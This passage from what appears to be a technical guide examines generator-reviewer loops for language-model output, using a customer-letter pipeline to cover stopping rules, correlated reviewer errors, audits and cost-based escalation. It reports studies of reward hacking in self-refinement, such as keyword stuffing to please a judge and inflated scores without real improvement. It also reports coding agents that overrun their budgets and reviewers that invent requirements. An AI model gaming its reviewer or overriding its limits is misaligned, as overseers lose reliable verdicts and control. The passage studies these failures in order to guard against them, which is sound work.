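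Their results also show why a builder shouldn't copy the thresholds. The first revision raised the reviewer's acceptance rate from about 33% to 99% but changed the average score by only 0.99 points. The score test would have counted a typical revision in that round as a stall, and only the similarity test could have kept the loop going. The acceptance rates are also weak evidence of quality. In a separate test, a single reviewer recognised only 58% of the abstracts the researchers had deliberately damaged, and the full version with several reviewers recognised 47%.

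Similarity between drafts can mislead, especially with letters, because correcting one wrong date may fix a letter completely while leaving it 99% the same. A near-identical draft is a sign that the loop is stuck only if the reviewer repeats the same complaint about the same passage. If the reviewer gives no scores, the repeated complaint can replace the score test.

Exact repeats need no threshold. The loop from the previous section can look for them with a few extra lines:

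```
draft = generate(task)
rejected = empty table of drafts and complaints
revisions = 0
repeat:
    if draft is in rejected:
        return draft, status "stuck", rejected[draft]
    review = check(draft)
    if review.approved:
        return draft, status "approved"
    rejected[draft] = review.complaints
    if revisions == 3:
        return draft, status "limit_reached", review.complaints
    draft = revise(draft, review.complaints)
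    revisions = revisions + 1
```

The program checks whether a letter is a repeat before it calls the reviewer. This avoids an unnecessary review. It also keeps a bad letter from getting another chance to pass unchanged with each resubmission, since a language model may give a different verdict when it reads the same letter again.

Stopping at the first repeat loses a few successes. Jiang and colleagues found that, of 83 exact-length runs in which Llama 3.1 8B returned to an earlier draft at the third revision or later, about 11% still succeeded within the eight revisions. For GLM-4 9B, about 3% of 120 such runs succeeded. A builder who finds a higher rate in the logs can wait for a second repeat before stopping.

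A letter marked "stuck" isn't necessarily bad. Of the company's 125 unresolved letters, 45 are good, and a generator may return a good letter unchanged because it has nothing to fix. Anyone who examines a stuck letter should check the reviewer's complaint as well as the text.

### Change something before trying again

If a loop is stuck, the builder can clear its history, bring in another model, supply missing information or start again from a fresh draft. Clearing the history is the easiest change. Jiang and colleagues continued the same 83 and 120 runs but showed the model only the task, its current draft and the latest feedback. The models were much more likely to write something new, but success rose only to 22% for Llama 3.1 8B and 8% for GLM-4 9B. On the other kinds of task, clearing the history sometimes made repetition worse, and it rarely changed the final result much.

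A different model can make a much larger difference. When GLM-4 9B revised its own first drafts on 240 exact-length tasks, it completed 8.3% of them. Llama 3.1 8B started from the same drafts and completed 85.4%. These drafts had not been through several failed revisions, so the gain on stuck items may be smaller. The better reviser was also hard to predict from size or price. The letter company could give a hundred unresolved letters to a second model and see how many pass, with a person reading the results.

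Some loops are stuck because the generator lacks a fact. If the reviewer can see the booking system and the generator can't, the generator may try one wrong appointment date after another. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) handles this case in a system that writes instructions for other agents. After a failed test, a model classifies the cause as a mistake in the work or a gap in knowledge. If it is a gap, the system searches for the missing information before the next revision. In the letter pipeline, the program could look up the appointment and add it to the generator's instructions.

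A loop may also be stuck because the reviewer's complaints are imprecise. Wang and colleagues found that when their reviewer didn't quote the faulty passage, the generator tended to edit unrelated sections and sometimes changed correct text. Revisions became more precise after they required the reviewer to quote the exact passage for every criticism. A builder should read the complaints from a few dozen stuck items before paying for a stronger generator.

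Park found that complete rewrites often dropped things the previous version had got right, and so designed a system that edits only the faulty parts. That is clearly the better choice for a letter with one wrong date, but a fresh draft makes more sense if the whole approach is wrong. One failed olympiad proof that Huang and Yang published relied on the false assumption that every tile in a grid must lie entirely to one side of certain squares. Everything after that assumption depended on it, so revising the later steps couldn't have saved the proof.

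A restart should count toward the same limit as the revisions. A limit of four drafts allows either one first draft with three revisions or two first drafts with one revision each. The reviewer has to check the new letter in full, including the points the old one passed. None of these studies compares restarts with extra revisions on the same stuck items, so a builder with enough traffic should randomly assign unresolved items to one or the other and compare the results.

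### Count consecutive verdicts

Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline combines revision, early stopping and restarts. The same model is both generator and reviewer, with different instructions for each job. It writes a solution, improves it once on its own and then reviews it step by step, listing errors and gaps in the argument. An optional check deletes mistaken complaints. If the generator disagrees with a complaint, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage to prevent misreading.

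The pipeline accepts a solution only if the reviewer passes it five times in a row, and gives up if serious faults persist. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the exact settings used in a run of the published code. Any failed review sends the solution back for repair and restarts the count of passes. An attempt ends without a solution after ten failed reviews in a row, and no attempt lasts longer than 30 iterations. The researchers ran 100 attempts at a problem in parallel to obtain at least one accepted solution. For two problems on the harder half of their test, no attempt succeeded.

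The letter company's reviewer approves 20% of bad letters and rejects 5% of good ones. If each review were independent, a bad letter would pass five in a row about once in 3,000 times, and 23% of good letters would fail at least one of the five. Requiring five passes in a row is still workable because a failed review leads to another revision and doesn't end the attempt. A good letter would almost never fail ten reviews in a row by chance.

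But real reviews, like the repeated blocks in Claude Code, are not independent. A model may miss the same error or repeat the same unfounded objection every time. Huang and Yang believe that a few extra reviews will usually catch a serious error that the first one missed, but they didn't measure this.

Restarts make strict acceptance more important because each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to approve a bad output. Suppose the company generates ten separate letters for a difficult case and sends the first that passes a single review. If all ten are bad, the chance that at least one gets through is 89%. If each letter had to pass five independent reviews, the chance would be about 0.3%.

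The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions, had each pick the best of 32 solutions. MathArena later ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition, and it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. These results support the procedure as a whole, but they don't separate the effect of the five passes from that of the extra reasoning or the repeated attempts.

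Reviewing every letter five times would be excessive, but the company could require two approvals in a row for any letter that promises money. It could also end a loop when two revisions have failed to resolve the same complaint. If a letter keeps alternating between approval and rejection, neither rule applies and the loop continues to the limit. The program should record the sequence of verdicts in such cases, because the alternation suggests that the reviewer's criteria are unclear or that the letter is borderline.

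### Who may add more rounds

The generator is a poor choice to decide whether a loop should run past its limit. *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, from Ramp Labs, part of a company that sells tools for controlling spending, describes an experiment with a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4. The agent had a budget of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and chose whether to continue when it reached the limit. It continued 97% of the time when the instructions presented continuing as the default, and 79% of the time when they presented both options neutrally. Some of those decisions to continue may have been right, because more budget would have let the agent finish. But changing the wording, which had nothing to do with the state of the work, moved the rate by 18 percentage points.

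Ramp Labs then gave the decision to a separate model that saw the task and a summary of the agent's work so far. The test used 100 tasks, half of which would succeed with more budget. Six models made the right choice between 49% and 67% of the time, and only two did clearly better than guessing. When the instructions included bad advice from a supposed colleague, accuracy ranged from 6% to 52%. When they included the task's actual chance of success, every model chose correctly every time.

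Despite two flaws, the experiment supports the narrow conclusion that the models could act on a probability but were bad at estimating one. Its mix of tasks is artificially even, and its text describes four of the six models as approving almost every request, although the published accuracy figures imply approval rates of 53% to 59%. A pipeline can calculate that probability from its logs as a rescue rate, and an ordinary program can then apply the rule without asking a model.

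In the letter pipeline, the program should enforce the limit, and neither the generator nor the reviewer should be able to change it. A named employee can grant extra rounds for a letter after changing something, such as adding a missing record or choosing another model. Each grant should have its own small limit, and the log should record who approved it and whether the letter passed afterward. If letters with extra rounds pass no more often than expected from the rescue rate, the company can stop granting extra rounds.

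## Measure how often the reviewer is right after several rounds

The company has the same evidence against a letter whether it is stuck or has simply run out of revisions, because in both cases the reviewer rejected the last draft. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the reviewer rejects good letters, how often it approves bad ones, and what share of the letters are bad. All three rates can be very different in the last round than on first drafts.

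### What one rejection means

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. With 100 bad letters and 900 good ones, the odds that a letter is bad are 1 to 9. The reviewer is 16 times as likely to reject a bad letter (80%) as a good one (5%). Multiplying the odds by 16 gives 16 to 9, or a 64% chance that a rejected letter is bad. This matches the direct count, in which 80 of the 125 rejected letters are bad.

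How often a rejection is right depends on the generator as much as on the reviewer. If a better generator left only 20 bad letters in 1,000, the same reviewer would reject 16 of them along with 49 good ones, so only about 25% of the rejected letters would be bad.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates reads the 125 letters, and its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. It rejects 64 of the 80 bad letters and about two of the 45 good ones, so a letter that both reject is bad about 97% of the time. It approves the other 59 or so, but 16 of those (27%) are bad, nearly three times the share among all 1,000 letters. Its approval doesn't cancel the earlier rejection because the company's reviewer gives stronger evidence when it rejects than when it approves. *Odds Law* (2026) explains that an independent approval multiplies the odds that the work is correct by a fixed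 factor, which here is 95% divided by 20%, or 4.75.

If the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, it rejects all 125 letters, and the chance that a rejected letter is bad stays at 64%. Most real cases fall in between. For example, if it rejected 64 of the bad letters and half of the good ones, a letter rejected twice would have a 74% chance of being bad.

The company's log shows that repeated reviews are far from independent. The fourth review covered 140 letters and approved 15. Since 45 of the rejected letters were good, the reviewer read at most 60 good letters in that round and rejected at least three quarters of them, compared with 5% of good letters overall. A test on first drafts would not reveal this higher rate. The rate can be higher even if the reviewer has not become stricter, because good letters mostly pass early and those that remain are often the ones that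 trigger an unfounded objection.

### Why reviewers repeat each other's mistakes

A model that reads a letter twice has the same training, instructions and gaps in its knowledge both times. Chance variation changes some verdicts, but if the model has misunderstood the refund policy, it will probably reject the letter again. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models check research reports and coding sessions against specific requirements. Taking the majority of several votes from one model made verdicts more accurate, but nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes. Mathematical proofs that repeating a check makes it more reliable assume that the checks are independent, and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that correlated verdicts from a model don't meet that condition.

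Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten reviewers, built from five small open models with two sets of instructions each, to choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent reviewers:

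```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)
```

For the ten reviewers this gives about 3.5. The paper also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent reviewers. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would. The errors of strong and weak models were much less correlated (0.07), but a panel that mixed them was slightly less accurate than the three strong models alone.

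In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Filtering by confidence doesn't remove shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected one automated judge's most confident mistakes and gave the same items to language models, which repeated the mistake in 96% of their verdicts, against an expected 50%.

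Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading models varied more, overlapping by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. If those figures are shares of the models' combined errors, the overlap is still several times what chance would produce at such low error rates, but most errors were not shared between models. A second model can therefore add information. How much it adds depends on the task, so the company has to measure the overlap on its own letters.

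Having a generator review its own work is especially risky. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images and then checked the answers. The models approved 71% of their own wrong answers. All six were also more likely to approve a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's general leniency. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because 79% of the new answers repeated the old error. In Tanveer's mathematics experiment, however, the same-model reviewer caught more wrong answers than the outside reviewer did.

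A second check is more reliably independent when it uses different evidence than when it uses a different model. A program that looks up the appointment in the booking system can be wrong, for instance if the record is out of date, but it won't misread the letter as a language model might.

### False rejections of code, proofs and papers

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to judge, without running tests, whether short programs met a written requirement. The models rejected many programs that the benchmarks listed as correct, and rejected more when they also had to explain the fault and supply a fix. Jin and Chen warn that reviewers can invent constraints, predict crashes without evidence or treat matters of style as faults.

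In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six newer models. With the original programs and scoring, their average false rejection rate was 15% when they gave only a verdict and 20% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. The older models' rates were 42% and 61%. Farrag then found that some of the benchmark's tests had never run and that many programs had the wrong label. On the programs that passed an audit, the newer models' false rejection rate was 10.6% with only a verdict and 16.0% with an explanation and a fix, and they approved about 1% of the buggy programs.

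Even those figures overstated how often the reviewers rejected correct programs. When asked for an explanation and a fix, at least one reviewer had rejected each of 135 audited programs labelled "correct", and a closer look showed that 77 of them were defective. With corrected labels, false rejection fell to 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% with an explanation and a fix. Farrag searched the rejected programs harder than the others, which favours the reviewers, but the audit still shows that a rejection counted as false may be right because the answer key is wrong.

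Peng and colleagues found two common mistakes. A model may add a condition that the requirement doesn't contain, which they call *requirement expansion*, or accept work that meets only part of the requirement. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding sessions but lenient with research reports, so a reviewer's record on one kind of work doesn't predict its record on another. The best models scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding sessions, where the score is the average of accuracy on met requirements and accuracy on unmet ones. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5%.

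Tests on mathematical proofs show the trade-off between missing flawed work and rejecting valid work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 proofs, of which experts had already judged 10 flawed and 11 valid. A reviewer that read each proof as a whole missed two of the flawed ones. A stricter reviewer, which had to justify every step in writing, caught all 10 but rejected three of the valid proofs. It rejected one of those because the proof relied on a convention that specialists take for granted, and the reviewer treated the missing statement as a gap.

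Sometimes a reviewer objects to the type of work rather than to a fault in it. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated peer review of computer science papers. Three model reviewers gave machine-written papers slightly higher scores than human-written papers on the same topics. In the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, human judges who didn't know who had written each paper preferred the human one in 57% of judgements and the machine one in 33%. Those pairs were the most likely to produce disagreement, so the percentages don't describe all the papers.

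Li and colleagues also followed human-written papers about the risks and failures of AI models through five rounds of revision. GPT-5.5's average score for them fell from 5.00 to 4.75 and never reached the 6 needed for acceptance, although the real conference had accepted several of them. The letter company could have a similar problem with letters that refuse a refund or admit a mistake. If the reviewer marks them down for sounding negative, no revision can satisfy it without changing what the letters have to tell the customer.

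### Why a late approval is weaker

Suppose 100 letters stay bad however often the generator revises them, and each review independently passes 20% of the bad letters it reads. The first review passes 20, and the next three pass 16, about 13 and about 10, so 59 bad letters have gone out after four reviews. In the running example, 20% is the false acceptance rate of the last verdict on each letter, after all its reviews. To keep the total at 20% over four independent reviews, each one could pass only about 5% of bad letters. A builder who measures false acceptance on single drafts will underestimate it for the whole loop.

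Late rounds also contain a higher share of bad letters, so a higher share of the reviewer's approvals are wrong even if its error rates don't change. With the same error rates as before, about 8% of its approvals are wrong in the first review if 30% of the letters are bad, and 46% are wrong in the fourth review if 80% are bad.

Correlated verdicts reduce the number of lucky approvals, because a reviewer that always gives the same verdict won't pass an unchanged letter it has already rejected. But a revision changes the wording, and a complaint can disappear even though the fault remains. Li and colleagues compared papers before and after revision and identified complaints that were missing from the later reviews. Human annotators found that the revision had addressed only 81 (47%) of the 174 missing complaints that a change to the text could have resolved. Some of the others may never have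 been real faults, but a builder can't take a missing complaint as proof of a repair.

Jin and colleagues found that wrong approvals persisted in loops of five rounds. Across their five sets of medical questions, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end and had the reviewer's approval, while at most 6% were corrected. The models were small and the reviewer was unusually lenient, so these results show what can happen but can't be used to estimate rates for other loops.

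To limit wrong approvals, *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* proposes a rule based on past runs for which the builder knows which outputs were correct. The builder chooses the highest acceptable chance that the first accepted output is wrong, and the procedure calculates how high the reviewer's score must be in each round for an output to be accepted. This limit holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. The method also needs correct labels, which the company can get from the audit described below.

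### Reward hacking in self-refinement

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving the work behind it. Researchers had mostly studied it in training, where an algorithm adjusts a model to earn higher scores. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also happen in a review loop, where the model never changes.

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, gave comments and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. Both had the same written criteria, covering grammar, depth, detail and style. Each loop ran for five rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, always with the same model in both roles.

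They then collected two more sets of scores. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, and three of them graded each essay without seeing any other version of it. An "offline" judge, the same model with the same criteria, also graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop gave the original essays about the same scores as the human graders did. Its scores then rose well above theirs. The human scores fell in the last round, except those for grammar and punctuation, which kept rising along with the judge's. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation came from the loop and not simply from using a model as a judge. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human scores improved in the later rounds.

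Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds of the conversation. When the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, there was a clear gap between the judge and the human graders, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Their explanation is that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way. They didn't test this directly, they used only a few essays, and their models are now old. Still, it is easy to give the reviewer each letter without the earlier conversation, and the offline judge's results support doing so.

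Later work found similar behaviour in other kinds of loop. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to earn better scores from a judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the system told the agent to begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, measured breakdowns in reasoning in machine-written papers, such as claims with no build-up and citations with no stated purpose. When they told a model about the measures and asked it to revise the papers, it improved the scores without repairing the reasoning. Revision worked better when the system checked every edit against the original paper and the experiment's records.

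Approvals can rise while quality falls even if the generator isn't exploiting the reviewer. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran stress tests in which small models had to keep revising under badly matched instructions. In one test on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 70% on the first answers to 12% after five revisions. In 55% of cases, a revision replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and the reviewer approved 24% of those revisions by majority vote. Under favourable conditions, five revisions raised accuracy from 74% to 87.5%.

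Wu and colleagues derive a simple test for whether another revision is worthwhile. It compares the chance that the current draft is good with a threshold:

```
threshold = chance of fixing a bad draft / (chance of fixing a bad draft + chance of spoiling a good one)
```

If a draft's chance of being good is above the threshold, another revision does more harm than good on average. Each of the company's rejected letters has a 36% chance of being good. If a revision fixes 10% of bad letters and spoils 20% of good ones, the threshold is 33%, so the company should stop revising. The 20% figure is realistic, because among Farrag's false rejections with corrected labels, 29% of the proposed fixes broke a working program or didn't run.

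### Audit a random sample

Before the company can calculate any of this, experts have to read some of the letters and judge which are actually good. The company should randomly sample letters from three groups: unresolved letters, letters approved in the last round, and letters approved earlier. At 15 last-round approvals a day, a sample of 100 takes about a week to collect. The table shows possible results that fit the running example.

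| Group | Letters a day | Bad letters in a sample of 100 | 95% interval for the share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 125 | 64 | 54% to 73% |
| Approved in the last round | 15 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| Approved earlier | 860 | 2 | 0.6% to 7% |

The interval shows how much the result could differ from the true share by chance. Sampling 400 unresolved letters would narrow the range from 54–73% to about 59–69%, but would take four times the work. The result for early approvals is imprecise, because 0.6% to 7% of 860 letters is 5 to 60 bad letters a day.

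The company needs all three samples because the false rejection rate depends on how many good letters the reviewer approves as well as how many it rejects. The unresolved letters show only that the reviewer rejects about 45 good letters each day. Together, the samples imply about 900 good letters in total, which gives a false rejection rate of 5%.

Before the experts start, the company should mix the three groups of letters and remove the verdicts, complaints and round numbers. An expert who knows that the reviewer rejected a letter four times will look harder for faults in it. Two experts should judge each letter separately and then settle any disagreements. In the study by Peng and colleagues, two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of items. The whole job took about 500 hours for 2,458 items, or about 12 minutes each. Short letters should take less time.

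Once the experts have recorded their verdicts, the company should show them the reviewer's complaints and let them reconsider. In Farrag's study, a closer look revealed 39 more faulty programs, and a reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them. The company should keep both the original and revised verdicts to see how often the reviewer noticed something the experts had missed and how often a persuasive complaint may have swayed them.

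A builder who uses the audited letters to improve the reviewer needs to test it on a fresh sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its developers used for tuning, but on only 52% of the full set of 54. The company should also repeat the audit whenever it changes the generator, because a reviewer's error rates can depend on which model produced the work, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026).

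### Signs of trouble in the logs

Between audits, the builder can use the logs to decide where to look. One warning sign is a jump in approvals in the last round. The company's rescue rates fall from 50% to 30% and then 11%, as one would expect if the easy letters pass first. If the last round approved 40%, the builder should check whether the reviewer can see the round number or has instructions to be lenient at the end. A rescue rate that levels off is also suspicious, because if only bad letters remained and each review passed 20% of them by chance, the rate would stay at 20% in every round.

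The builder should also compare each approved draft with the rejected draft before it. If the passage the reviewer complained about hasn't changed, the reviewer may have approved the draft by chance. If the reviewer raises a new complaint in every round about text it has already read, those complaints may be unfounded.

Some patterns appear only across many letters. If a stock phrase that echoes the reviewer's criteria spreads through the approved letters, that suggests the generator has learned to write what the reviewer approves. If nearly all refund refusals end up unresolved, the reviewer may be rejecting the decision to refuse rather than the writing. To check for inflated scores, the builder can have a fresh copy of the reviewer grade the first and last drafts separately, without the conversation. If the scores inside the loop rise and the fresh scores don't, experts should read those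 letters first, but the company should keep them out of the random sample so they don't distort the measured error rates.

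## Choose between shipping, escalating and withholding by cost

The audit shows that an unresolved letter has a 64% chance of being bad. The best choice also depends on the costs of a bad letter, of sending nothing and of an employee's time. The company can work out the average cost of shipping, escalating and withholding, and choose the option with the lowest.

### The cost of each exit

The calculation needs five quantities:

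- *p*: the chance that the item is bad
- *L*: the loss from shipping a bad item
- *w*: the loss from giving no output
- *h*: the cost of one review by a person
- *m*: the share of bad items that the person misses

The average cost of each exit is then:

```
ship      =  pL
withhold  =  w
escalate  =  h + pmL
```

Escalating costs *h* every time, because the person has to read good items as well as bad ones. It also costs *pmL*, because the bad items the person misses still go out.

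Suppose a bad letter costs the company $50 in phone calls, corrections and goodwill payments. Withholding a letter costs $20, mostly because the customer calls to ask where it is. An employee takes 12 minutes to check a letter, which costs $8 at $40 an hour, and misses 10% of the bad ones. With *p* at 0.64, shipping costs an average of $32 a letter, withholding $20 and escalating $11.20. For 125 unresolved letters a day, the totals are $4,000, $2,500 and $1,400, so the company should escalate them.

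The result depends heavily on how many bad letters the employee catches. If the employee caught only 15% of them, *m* would be 0.85 and escalating would cost $35.20, the most of the three options, because the company would pay for every review and still send out most of the bad letters. At *p* = 0.64, the employee has to catch at least 25% of bad letters for escalating to cost less than shipping, and at least 62.5% for it to cost less than withholding.

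### Thresholds

Setting two costs equal gives the value of *p* at which the better choice changes.

| Comparison | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ship or withhold | Ship if *p* is below *w* / *L* | 0.4 |
| Ship or escalate | Ship if *p* is below *h* / (*L*(1 − *m*)) | About 0.18 |
| Escalate or withhold | Escalate if *p* is below (*w* − *h*) / (*mL*) | 2.4 |

A probability can't reach 2.4, so with these costs escalating is always better than withholding. The company should ship letters with a probability below 0.18 and escalate the rest. The 0.4 threshold matters only when no employee is available, for instance if a letter has to go out overnight.

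The same thresholds apply to letters that the reviewer approved. In the audit, 30% of the letters approved in the last round were bad. Shipping one of these costs $15 on average and escalating it costs $9.50, so an employee should check them too. Of the letters approved in earlier rounds, 2% were bad, and shipping one costs $1 on average.

A builder can also check whether escalation is worth setting up. Escalation compares best with the other two options when shipping and withholding cost the same, at *p* = *w* / *L*. Putting that value into the formula shows that escalation can be the cheapest option only if *h* is less than (1 − *m*)*w*. In the example, that limit is $18. For an employee who catches 15% of bad letters, it is $3, so no unresolved letter would be worth an $8 review.

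### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the employee repairs every bad letter they catch at no further cost and passes every good one. Neither is quite true, but a builder can add the missing costs. If each repair takes $10 of work, the average cost of escalating rises from $11.20 to $16.96. Withholding becomes cheaper than escalating once a repair costs more than about $15. If the employee also stops 10% of the good letters, so those customers get nothing, the average rises by only 72 cents.

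The formula also treats *h* as fixed, but a review takes longer to arrive when other work is waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one person. Each agent can look for missing information, ask the person or get on with other parts of its task. They proved that no rule applied to each task separately is optimal, because one agent's question delays the answers to the others. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for these delays cut costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

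Reviewing 125 letters a day at 12 minutes each takes 25 hours, which is more than three full-time employees can do. If the company has only one, the queue grows, and the cost of a review then includes the harm to customers whose letters wait. Once that cost reaches $16.80, escalating is no longer cheaper than withholding. A simple remedy is to raise *h* in the formula when the queue is long. Wang, Liu and Wang mention that customer-service agents at OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, follow escalation rules whose thresholds the company can adjust when it is short of staff.

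### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The choice between shipping and withholding is an old problem in pattern recognition. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 for systems that recognise printed characters, and in 1970 described the trade-off between errors and unanswered cases. A system that can't tell whether a smudged mark is a 3 or an 8 may do better to give no answer. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state *Chow's rule*, which is to give no answer if the chance of error is above a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and of no answer. Chow called this "rejecting" an observation, which here means withholding an output, not a reviewer's rejection. In the letter pipeline, the threshold is *w* / *L*, or 0.4.

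Jiang (2026) points out in *Answer or Abstain* that when there are only two possible answers, Chow's rule never withholds if giving no answer is at least half as bad as an error. The likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time. But a letter's chance of error can exceed one half, because a company that thinks a letter is probably wrong can't send its opposite. A threshold above one half therefore still makes sense for letters.

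*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes that tests tell a language model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. Jiang shows that this is Chow's rule with the cost of not answering set at 1 − *t*. The letter company's costs correspond to *t* = 0.6, which gives a penalty of 1.5 points.

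Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to giving no answer. But if a person then has to decide, the expected loss depends on how accurate that person is on the particular case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer* to account for this. Its example is a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them than the model, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

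*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) counts the cost of deferring as the expert's own errors plus any fee for asking. This is the idea behind *h* + *pmL*. If there is no fee and all errors are equally bad, the system should defer only when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. The paper's expert decides each case from scratch and may get an easy one wrong, whereas the letter company's employee starts from a draft and is assumed never to spoil a good one.

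Learning-to-defer methods usually train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. Most builders buy a model and can't retrain it, but they can measure *m* separately for each kind of letter. If only the accounts department notices what goes wrong in refund letters, *m* is lower for accounts than for customer service, and the program should send those letters to accounts. *Learning to defer* also covers choosing between several experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews the methods.

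The expert can also be a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a model's answer will be correct while the model is still writing it, and hands the task to a stronger model if the answer will probably be wrong. In the letter pipeline, this would count as another revision because no person has decided anything.

### Let a program apply the rule

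A pipeline could instead tell the generator or the reviewer what mistakes cost and let it choose the exit, but models differ widely in when they escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well eight models make this choice. The models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and either acted on each one or escalated it. They were told how accurate a prediction of that kind was likely to be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. According to a fitted line, two other models would have escalated more than half of their predictions even at a stated accuracy of 100%. A builder who swaps one model for another may therefore change the number of escalations without meaning to.

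Stating the costs helped some models. When a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, the right policy was to escalate whenever accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini followed that policy in 65% of cases without the cost information, and in 87% with it and more time to reason. The small model Qwen3.5-9B improved only from 62% to 64% with the costs alone, but reached 79% when it could also reason at length. After training on worked examples, it applied the policy almost perfectly. But when the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the trained model filled in a made-up figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at the same cost ratio.

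In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models hardly changed how often they declined to answer as the penalty for a mistake rose from 0.1 points to 100. The researchers then applied the cost rule outside the model, using the model's stated confidence. On very hard exam questions with high penalties, this raised the scores of all ten models tested, but every model still scored below the zero it would have earned by never answering. Most had stated far more confidence than their accuracy justified, and the rule can't correct for a bad estimate of *p*.

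A prompt's wording can also affect how often a model declines to answer more than the required confidence does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models with a required confidence of 75%. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% barely changed how often they declined. Larger models may follow the threshold better. Moon reports that four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues declined more often as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they too would have scored higher by never answering.

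An ordinary program should therefore apply the rule, with *p* taken from the company's own audit of the same kind of work the program will handle. When Moon adjusted confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, a threshold applied outside the model did worse at 75% than the single line of instructions. Chow's rule is also not the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, according to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. The letter company could keep separate figures for appointment letters, refunds and refusals.

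### What the average hides

A low average cost can hide harm that the company should not accept, partly because an average lets savings on some items offset losses on others. That is reasonable only if savings can repair the losses. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records, the money saved on answering other customers' letters won't restore them. Acting immediately also gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

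The usual protection is a hard rule that applies whatever the value of *p*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines such a rule with a probability threshold, so an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set limit. The guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so a company that took this literally would need a person to confirm all 1,000 letters a day. A more workable test is whether the company would notice a mistake and could correct it before it did serious harm. A second letter can correct a wrong appointment date if it arrives before the appointment. If the program holds every letter for an hour before sending it, an employee can cancel it in that time.

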